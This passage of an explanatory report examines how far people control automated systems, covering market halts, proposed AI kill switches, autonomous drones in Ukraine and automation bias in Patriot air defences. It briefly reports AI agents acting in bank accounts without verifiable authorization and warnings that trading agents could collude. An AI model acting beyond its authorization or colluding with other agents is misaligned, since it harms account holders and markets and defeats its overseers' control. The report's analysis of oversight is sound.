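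The program worked correctly throughout. A human was in the loop, since the program could sell nothing until the trader confirmed the order, and the trader confirmed it. The fixed limits did more good than the warnings, and a fixed limit on the size of a whole basket would have stopped the order completely. The program also sold slowly, so it had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the same trader, now on the loop, noticed and stopped it.

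Citigroup's mistake suggests that human approval may not keep people in control. People who see hundreds of warnings, most of which don't matter, learn to click through them. Someone approving an AI agent's trades would face the same temptation, and would often know less about the reasons for each trade than the Citigroup trader knew about that basket.

### Halting one share at a time

In 2010 Accenture shares traded at one cent, which should no longer be possible in the United States. Since 2013 exchanges have had to keep trades in each share inside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

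The rule had its hardest test on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

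The halts probably made this worse. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell those shares. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were halted. Market makers could not tell what the funds' holdings were worth or sell the shares to protect themselves, so many quoted very low prices for the funds or none. The funds then hit their own price limits and stopped trading too.

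Each halt gave people five minutes to think about one share but removed a price they needed to value something else. Exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen but kept the bands, which had at least prevented trades at absurd prices within seconds.

### Halting everything

Halting the whole market avoids this problem because all prices freeze together. American exchanges introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day.

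The 7% halt came into effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

| Date | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|
| March 9 | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the four days and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market, but its members had designed and used the system they were judging. More importantly, nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. On three of the four days the index finished lower than when trading stopped, but investors had good reason to sell, since much of the world economy was closing down, and halts aren't supposed to prevent a fall like that.

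A market-wide halt stops sellers as well as buyers. In the crash of 2010, traders withdrew separately while others kept selling, which deepened the fall. Opposing armies have nothing comparable, because no exchange can halt both sides.

### Does a coming halt speed up selling?

Suppose a fund has to sell shares before the end of the day, and the index is down 6%. The fund's manager would prefer to sell slowly. But another fall of one percentage point would halt the market, and the manager might be unable to finish, so it is safer to sell now. If many managers think this way, their sales push the fall to 7% and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

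Subrahmanyam (1994) modeled the idea mathematically in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In the model, traders who feared a halt traded earlier, which could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the possibility of a halt lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, and the pull toward a halt grows stronger as prices approach the limit.

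In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. On January 7, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about a minute. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in use for four days.

After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, leaving shareholders unable to sell. In the United States, the market has to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts only 15 minutes. This difference may be why the American working group found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. The Chinese case isn't clean evidence either, because investors there were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

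All this evidence comes from markets in which people still made many of the decisions to sell. A trading agent could calculate the odds of a halt continuously and sell earlier than a person would, which would strengthen the effect. It could also hold its position, since a 15-minute wait hardly matters to a long-term investor. Nobody has yet been able to find out which response is more common.

### Undoing trades and buying what nobody wants

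Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but they are reluctant to do it. After Knight's error they cancelled trades in only six shares, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight bore nearly all of its losses. Being strict makes sense because a buyer who steps in during a crash helps to end it, and will be less willing to do so if an exchange may later cancel the purchase. Firms also have more reason to check their programs if they can't expect exchanges to undo their mistakes.

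If prices keep falling after the halts end, a central bank can buy assets. In March 2020 the US Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as needed. The Bank of England intervened on a smaller scale in September 2022, when British pension funds were using strategies that forced them to sell government bonds as prices fell. Their sales lowered prices further, which forced more sales. The Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds but had to buy only £19.3 billion to stop the spiral.

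People, not trading programs, had set up that spiral, so the episode shows that a central bank can stop a feedback loop whatever its cause. The Bank acted five days after the British government announced the tax cuts that started the fall. That was quick for a committee, but a flash crash is over before a committee can meet. Rescues also give investors who come to expect them less reason to prepare for a crisis.

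### From monitoring to kill switches

Regulators designed most of these restraints for programs that follow instructions. In 2026 central bankers began to ask whether these restraints would also work for AI agents that make their own plans.

Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, had warned in 2024 that AI could make traders more alike. In October 2025, he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He described the job as monitoring whether AI was spreading as expected, and mentioned herding as something to watch. If the Bank saw a problem, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

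The Treasury Committee later criticized the Bank of England for a "wait-and-see" approach. London South East reports that the Bank rejected this in April 2026 and pointed to its tests of whether AI agents would herd. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank still found no use of AI agents that threatened the whole system, but expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

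In her speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on June 30, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. The arithmetic supports her view, because if an agent makes 10,000 trades a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, checking them all takes almost 28 hours. The firm would need at least four people working without a break through London's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, and they would probably be about as inattentive as the Citigroup trader was.

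But Breeden's point is about approving every action, so a firm could still require approval for an agent's overall plan, or for any trade above $10 million. She said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary, but did not specify them. A news report carried by Euronext described the speech as a shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

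Breeden also asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Three months later her superior, Governor Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

### What would an AI kill switch turn off?

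A switch for the whole market could halt all trading, as exchanges already do. Or it could turn off only the AI agents while other trading continues, which would be new and riskier than it sounds.

In the earlier example of 100 funds, a fall of 1% led 47 funds to sell and two to buy. Each net sale lowered the price by 0.02%, so the next fall was 0.9%. Suppose AI agents run 40 of the sellers and neither of the buyers. If the authorities turn off the agents, seven sellers and two buyers remain. Their five net sales lower the price by only 0.1%, and the crash quickly fades.

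This works if market makers keep quoting. If they use AI agents too, the switch removes them along with the sellers, and each remaining sale moves the price further. If each sale moves the price by 0.18% instead of 0.02%, the five net sales lower the price as much as the 45 did before. With even fewer market makers left, turning off the agents makes the crash worse. An authority would therefore need to know which firms use agents, and for what, before using the switch. Halting the whole market requires no such knowledge, which is a strong argument for doing that instead.

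The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to try to learn more about such markets in advance. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. An outline with the same title describes plans to compare these agents with programs that follow simple rules, find out what makes the agents act alike, and see whether they make a crisis worse. The researchers also want to test ways of changing the agents' behavior. The project was still under way in November.

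Breeden hopes such work can explore ideas such as building public goals into what an agent tries to achieve. For example, an agent might give up some profit to avoid selling into a falling market. Any firm that did this alone would lose money to its rivals, so a regulator would have to require it of every firm and find a way to check compliance. The simulation may also be misleading if the agents act differently when real money is involved.

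### Faster than a bank can respond

By November the warnings had become more frequent, though the central banks still described the danger as mostly in the future. Hall warned that month that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity. He was describing what they could do, so he did not contradict what he had told Parliament a year earlier.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar distinction on November 16. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he did not think generative AI was widely used for autonomous trading yet. Like Hall, he worried that traders who relied on similar models could make the same mistakes and disrupt a whole market, for example if someone manipulated the data.

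Barr also warned about bank deposits. An agent managing a family's savings might detect that another bank pays more interest, or that its own bank seems to be in trouble, and move the money at once. Even without agents, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next, and regulators closed the bank. Many of those customers had to hear the rumor, believe it and log in, whereas agents could move money without these steps, even at night.

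A halt would do more harm here than in a share market. An investor who can't sell for 15 minutes loses little, but a company that can't reach its deposits may be unable to pay its staff. Barr also said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without any authorization the bank could verify. The bank then doesn't know whether the customer wants a withdrawal, so it can't easily decide whether to block it.

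The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed the same danger in its November 26 report. Business Quarter notes that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments even if each did what its owner intended. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank also warned in the report that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

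People also herd, according to the report. Many hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, borrow money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. When some of them cut their positions in 2026, they helped push up the French government's borrowing costs. AI agents may make herding faster or larger, but removing them from the market would not end it.

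### Stopping is easier than steering

A market-wide halt gives the people in charge 15 minutes, but it doesn't show them what the programs were doing. Investigators needed months to reconstruct half an hour of trading in 2010. In practice, the people in charge use the halt to check their data, find money and look for bargains, and then they turn the same programs back on.

They have little choice, because nobody could run today's market by hand. In the second half of 1968, the New York Stock Exchange had to close on most Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up with the paperwork. It traded about 13 million shares on an average day that year, while American markets now handle more than ten billion a day. When the pandemic forced the exchange to close its trading floor in March 2020, it ran on electronic trading alone for two months, but no modern exchange has tried to run without electronic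 trading.

People's control over automated trading is uneven on three measures: whether they can understand the system, change its course in time, and take the task back. They can interrupt trading very well and understand individual failures afterwards, but they could take trading back only if they accepted far less trading. They also changed the rules after the crashes of 1987, 2010 and 2015, as one would expect if they were still in charge. However, these changes mostly added automatic rules, and none returned trading decisions to people.

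Authorities could do more to shape automated markets, for example by making speed less valuable. For years, Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds. It switched to continuous matching in March 2020 to align with the other major exchanges.

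## How far have armed forces handed over the choice of targets, and why?

Armed forces let machines shoot down missiles and let drones steer the last few hundred meters to a target a pilot has picked. They rarely let a machine pick a target on the ground. The best-documented recent exception is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

| What the machine does | Examples | What people still decide | Use in war |
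|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots down missiles and aircraft | Phalanx, Patriot | When to turn on the automatic mode, and when to stop it | Certain, but uncommon in automatic mode |
| Searches an area for a type of target | Harpy, some anti-tank bombs | The area and the type of target | Certain for small areas |
| Finishes an attack after losing its radio link | Molniya, Lupynis | Which object to attack | Widespread in Ukraine |
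| Picks an object at a place that people chose | V2U, the Zaporizhzhia drone | The place and the type of target | Likely, mostly on Ukrainian evidence |
| Shares out targets within a group of drones | Swarmer's software | The area to attack, and whether to attack | Small groups only |

### Shooting down missiles

Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces have had automated air defenses such as the Phalanx since at least the 1980s but have seldom used their automatic modes in war.

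Letting computers target incoming missiles is the easiest handover to justify. Nobody is aboard a missile, few other objects move like one, and a crew that hesitates may die. But a computer can mistake some aircraft for missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

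Ukraine is now automating defense against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95% of the interception and has worked in combat. The remaining 5% could include the decision to attack, so the percentage doesn't show how much authority the system has.

### Searching for a type of target

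The Harpy searches for radars, which are easy to recognize because they broadcast a distinctive signal. Other munitions search for vehicles. In 2003 an American bomber dropped bombs on an Iraqi armored column, and the small charges inside the bombs used sensors to find vehicles below. The charges could search only a few hundred meters of ground, so the crew largely determined what the charges would hit by choosing where to drop the bombs.

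The larger the area a weapon searches, the less its users know about what it will find. Britain designed its Brimstone missile to search for columns of Soviet tanks by radar. British rules in Afghanistan required a person to identify each target, so the radar search was of little use there. The air force added a laser seeker so that a crew could mark a particular vehicle. The US Navy withdrew an anti-ship missile that searched for Soviet vessels beyond the horizon, after officers had worried for years that it might hit the wrong ship.

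Both forces took back a choice they had been ready to give to a machine. But neither was fighting an enemy that would have taken advantage of the slower pace, so these cases are weak evidence of what an army would do against an equally capable enemy.

### The disputed case in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that forces allied with Libya's government had used several kinds of drone in 2020 to pursue the retreating convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone made by STM, and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets around the world presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

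The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Wreckage might not show which mode a drone was in, since the same drone can fly with or without a pilot. The Libyan case is therefore evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield by 2020, but not that one selected and attacked a person there on its own.

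### Finishing what a pilot started

Most attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy tries to jam. Hills can also block the signal as the drone descends. Both armies therefore use software that keeps the drone on course after the pilot has picked a target.

A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test of one such drone, the Lupynis, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, waited for a signal that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the moving car by itself. Its computer takes over for the last 500 meters, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometers an hour. If the link fails during those seconds, nobody can call off the attack, even if a school bus pulls up. The drone's makers insist that people select the targets.

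Russia has put similar software on a cheap mass-produced drone, the Molniya. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that every version in mass production has basic AI functions. The guidance software follows an object that moves and stands out from its background. It doesn't classify the object, so it could not tell an ambulance from an armored vehicle. Only the operator makes that judgment, before the software locks on.

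The military benefit is large. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI guidance had made Ukrainian drones three to four times as likely to hit their targets, and cited Bondar's finding that one or two drones could often replace eight or nine. These figures are consistent. If one in eight piloted drones hits its target, an army needs eight per hit on average, and quadrupling the hit rate reduces that to two.

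Some claims of autonomy are weaker. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian boats. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage for Bondar thought a person had probably steered the drone all the way.

### The drone without an antenna

On July 6, 2026, about six Russian drones approached Zaporizhzhia without sending any radio signals. One hit a wall near a gas station and killed a student and two men. Experts and Ukrainian officers told *The New York Times* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, but that it picked its exact target there by itself, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

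Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report by a Russian news site in exile, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts could read the computer from the fatal attack because it was not encrypted. They found pictures of the terrain along the route and code that they said showed which kinds of objects the drone was trained to attack.

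This evidence varies in strength. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The pictures of the terrain show only how the drone found its way. Only the code indicates that the drone chose its target, and the public has just the Ukrainian side's description of it. Reporters did photograph the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

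Even if the officials are right, people decided more than "fully autonomous" suggests, because they chose the gas station and the type of object to strike. A Harpy crew, by contrast, may not know where any radar is. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one gas station are a "specific target group", and that a person therefore selected them by the Pentagon's standard. But the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, because its users did not know exactly which object it would strike. The drone did not target the three people it killed, but apparently missed its target.

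Russia had probably used self-targeting drones before Zaporizhzhia. In April, Bondar concluded that it had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who took captured V2Us apart found enough computing power to recognize targets but no parts that would let an operator control them. Bondar also wrote that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. In August she told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a self-targeting Russian drone, so earlier deaths may have gone undocumented.

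Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has spoken of trials in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from these weapons.

### Groups that share out targets

A group of drones could divide several targets among themselves. One operator could then direct many drones at once, but might not know which drone was about to attack which target.

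Companies were promising drone swarms before armies had them. The Russian company Kronshtadt began promoting swarms in 2021, including one of up to ten small drones that would swap tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. V2U drones may be closer to working as a swarm, since the Ukrainians who studied them believe that they recognize one another by painted markings and act together.

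Ukraine has used small groups of drones in combat. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that soldiers had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. The soldiers set the target area and decided whether to attack, and the software worked out which drone would drop its bombs and when. One person can follow three drones, whereas Scharre imagines thousands cooperating along a whole front several decades from now.

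Developing software that chooses targets may no longer require a large company. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a freelance Russian team used Anthropic's coding tool to build software for swarms of attack drones. The software picks targets, including people, and no human can veto its choices. The finding covers only the writing of the software, which is much easier than making it work in combat.

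### The war in Ukraine at the end of 2026

Drones do most of the killing, but people still fly most of them. Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Like the counts of automated trades, this figure doesn't show how many of the decisions a machine made.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many attacks use machine guidance in their last stage. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of one Molniya type in September 2025, a rate of roughly 26,000 a year, while Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Machine guidance is therefore routine for some units and drone types, but most attacks probably do not yet use it.

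The change since early 2025 is clearer for the choice of targets. Bondar told GZERO Media then that "killer robots" had not arrived on the Ukrainian battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). She no longer says that about Russia. But such weapons remain rare. In November 2026, even campaigners against them said that armies had used them only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

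The Ukrainian and Russian armies also have software, called Delta and Svod respectively, that collects reports from drones and other sensors, maps the enemy and passes targets to artillery. Both governments claim that a commander always chooses among the options. In an Al Jazeera report carried by the Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, said it was impossible to find out how far that was true.

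There is much less evidence that machines choose targets in other current wars. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) refers to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and Africa, but mostly describes drone attacks in general. For example, drones reportedly killed at least 19 people in Sudan in one weekend, ten of them children, but Deen's account doesn't indicate that a machine chose the targets.

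### Why armies delegate

Soldiers and manufacturers most often give jamming as the reason for handing over the choice of targets, since a drone that needs no signal can keep working when signals are jammed. But an army can also defeat jamming without delegating anything, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long glass fiber. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones rose from about a fifth to 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. The fiber adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. So jamming gives armies a reason to change their drones, and they choose autonomy when they want more range or a bigger warhead than the fiber allows.

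A cable is less help with a shortage of pilots. They take time to train and usually fly one drone at a time, and each army hunts the other's. A drone that needs no pilot removes that limit. Yet according to Bondar, Russia still expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work.

Human control also slows an attack down. A truck that a drone spots at noon may be gone by the time a commander has seen the picture and sent back an order. Far behind the front, a pilot may have no connection to the drone and so be unable to follow the truck, while a preprogrammed drone can hit only stationary targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that Russia is working toward full autonomy largely because it would allow attacks on moving targets deep inside Ukraine without a satellite network like Starlink.

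An attacker with many weapons can tolerate errors by sending several at each target. Molfar and AIN suggest that even an error rate of 25% would hardly matter if the weapons were plentiful. If each drone independently goes wrong one time in four, two drones will both fail only one time in 16, and three drones one time in 64. But out of 1,000 drones, about 250 will still go wrong, and some of them will hit whatever the software mistook for a target. An army that attacks a city suffers little of this harm itself and so can ignore it, as the rivals in the earlier example ignored the accident losses they imposed on each other.

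Low prices make such numbers possible. An early Molniya cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. An army has a financial reason to keep a skilled person watching a $50,000 drone, but the pilot's time may be worth more than a $300 one.

Armed forces also hand over targeting decisions because they fear what the enemy will do. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Ukraine already faces this question. The head of its military AI center expects the advantage to go to whichever side's system has more data and understands it better, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). NPR reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, yet his own forces are testing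 weapons that choose their targets. These positions are consistent, since a country may fear an arms race and still not want to fall behind in it.

### One step at a time

In Ukraine, each handover of control to software has made the next seem like a small step. Piloted drones were so effective that both sides invested in jamming. The jamming justified software that could finish an attack without a pilot. That software needed an onboard camera and computer, which also allowed drones to recognize landmarks and types of vehicle.

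The equipment a weapon needs to navigate by itself has become much smaller and cheaper. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. A Russian cruise missile that does the same uses a guidance unit weighing about 20 kilograms, while newer Russian drones need only a computer the size of a credit card.

Molfar and AIN describe software that finds and classifies a target, then waits for an operator to confirm it. They argue that removing the confirmation requires no new hardware or software. A bank is in the same position if its agents can already execute trades and lack only permission.

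Soldiers and officials have often held back from letting software choose targets because they doubted it was good enough, as with the Patriot and Brimstone. Scharre says senior American officers generally want people to stay in the loop, although official policy doesn't require it. They have seen AI make mistakes, and even a system that passes every test may fail when an enemy tries to fool it. Scharre also thinks what works on the battlefield will decide the matter in the end. Doubts about reliability therefore delay delegation only as long as the machines are unreliable. An objection to letting machines kill at all would have to come from law or politics.

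McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate in Ukraine within a few years. She worries that the incentives to use them will override human judgment about whether an attack is proportionate and whether civilians are nearby. Drones in the war are becoming more autonomous, as she expects, but the return to cable-controlled drones shows that soldiers will keep a pilot when they have a practical way to do so.

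### Programs in four countries

| Country | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Budget request for 2026 | $13.4 billion for autonomy and uncrewed vehicles |
| China | January 2026 | More than 200 drones under one soldier, according to state television |
| Russia | Target for 2030 | 130,000 large drones a year |
| Israel | 2021 | More than 30 missions with groups of small drones, according to Israeli press reports |

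The American figure includes many vehicles that people steer by remote control, so it doesn't measure how far decisions have been delegated. Funding also hasn't guaranteed delivery. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator program, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In December 2025 it announced a squadron in the Middle East of one-way attack drones that cost about $35,000 each. It said they were designed to operate autonomously, which could mean only that they follow a programmed route.

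The Pentagon also wants to use AI higher up the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services, with AI sorting the information for commanders. The paper lists gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI. An army that relied on such a system could lose influence over its own decisions even if a person approved every shot.

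China's claims are the hardest to assess, because its army has not fought a major war since 1979. A demonstration on state television doesn't show how well 200 drones would cope with jamming, or how autonomous they were. Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", a point when combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre thinks it may be decades away.

Russia has concentrated on cheap, practical uses of AI instead of competing to build the most advanced models. It also depends on its adversaries for components. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in captured Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, and more than half came from companies based in the United States. A draft Russian law on AI, published in March 2026, would tighten state control over civilian uses but exempt defense.

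Israel has the longest record with weapons that search for targets, beginning with the Harpy around 1990. In 2021 its army used groups of small drones to find Hamas fighters in Gaza, but it is unclear from public accounts how autonomous the drones were. Israel's defense ministry set up a separate administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025.

### Could autonomy spare lives?

Machines can replace soldiers in the most dangerous jobs. This is the purpose of Fedorov's latest project, an "Army of Robots", according to Mukhina (2026) in *War's next tech leap*. However, remote control already provides most of this benefit. In December 2024, Ukrainian troops captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and people steered the ground robots remotely, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Autonomy would add protection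 mainly for the pilots, who are prime targets.

One argument for autonomous weapons is that they could harm fewer civilians than the weapons armies use now. Unlike an artillery shell, a weapon with a camera and good software could recognize that its target was a bus and turn away. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI for this reason. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might also obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves.

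Human control has not been enough to protect civilians. UN monitors attributed 577 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 to short-range drones, most of them flown by pilots watching live video. A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian pilots deliberately hunted civilians around the city of Kherson. Software that reliably blocked attacks on people in civilian clothes would have saved many of these victims. But the army that sends the drones also decides which targets the software rules out. In Zaporizhzhia, according to local air defense officials, Russia deliberately sent its new drones at gas stations. Better recognition would have made one attack there more effective by guiding the drone to the propane tanks instead of a wall.

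The Red Cross and human rights groups object that a machine cannot make the legal judgments an attack requires. Deciding whether destroying a truck justifies the danger to the people beside it takes more than recognizing the truck. Supporters can reply that the commander who picks the area could make that judgment, and the drone might still avoid buses. This is a reasonable argument for software that can only cancel an attack, but not for letting the same software start one.

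A weapon that harms civilians in a smaller share of attacks could still harm more civilians in total if armies use it more often. Suppose one piloted attack in ten harms a civilian, but only one autonomous attack in twenty does. An army that makes 100 piloted attacks harms ten civilians. If autonomous attacks are so cheap that the army makes 300 of them instead, it harms 15.

Nobody has published a comparison of civilian harm from autonomous and piloted drones in the same war, so both sides argue mostly from principle. One would be hard to make. A piloted drone usually sends back video of its last seconds, which its owners can study and investigators sometimes obtain. The drones at Zaporizhzhia sent nothing back, so unless another drone was watching, the people who launched them may have had to rely on news reports to find out what they had hit.

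## When a person approves each strike, who decides?

Decision-support systems only propose targets, and an officer must approve each strike. Their main weakness is that the officer can stop any strike but may be unable to tell which ones to stop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make the officer's approval a formality.

Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. An officer who approves them all lets through ten wrong strikes. One who refuses ten at random will, on average, let through nine wrong strikes out of 90, so the error rate is still 10%. One who refuses eight wrong targets and two right ones lets through two wrong strikes out of 90, or about 2%. The last two officers refuse equally often, so an army can't tell from the number of refusals whether its reviewers reduce the error rate.

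To recognize when a target is wrong, an officer needs time to look at each one and information that doesn't come from the system, such as fresh video of the building. The officer also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and to be free to refuse without being punished or routinely overruled. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, an officer who has an hour but only the system's own screen to look at can do little more than read the screen again.

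### One minute to identify a Tornado

In March 2003, an American crew operating a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the two men aboard. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. The system sent the object a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply.

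The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how little the Patriot crew could have known. The Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The Tornado's equipment for answering the query had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could have sent a second, simpler query, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

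The computer had classified the object as a missile partly because there was no reply. So when the crew took the missing reply as confirmation that the object was hostile, they were partly counting the same evidence twice.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

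### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give people more control by putting the Patriot launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. The Patriots stayed in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes what happened next.

Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for the nonexistent missile with its own sensor, found an American F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

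A person's order had released the weapon, although that person had not decided to fire. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Patriot's record gave crews good reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that all nine engagements almost certainly succeeded. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days.

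The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, so a crew could watch the screen for weeks without seeing a serious error. But Hawley also counts them as two out of 11 engagements, which means that almost one in five times a Patriot fired, its target was friendly. Real missiles were so rare that false alarms made up a large share of all alarms, even though the rate of false alarms was tiny. A crew that judged the system by its quiet days would trust its alarms far too much.

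Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, and he concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's identifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software.

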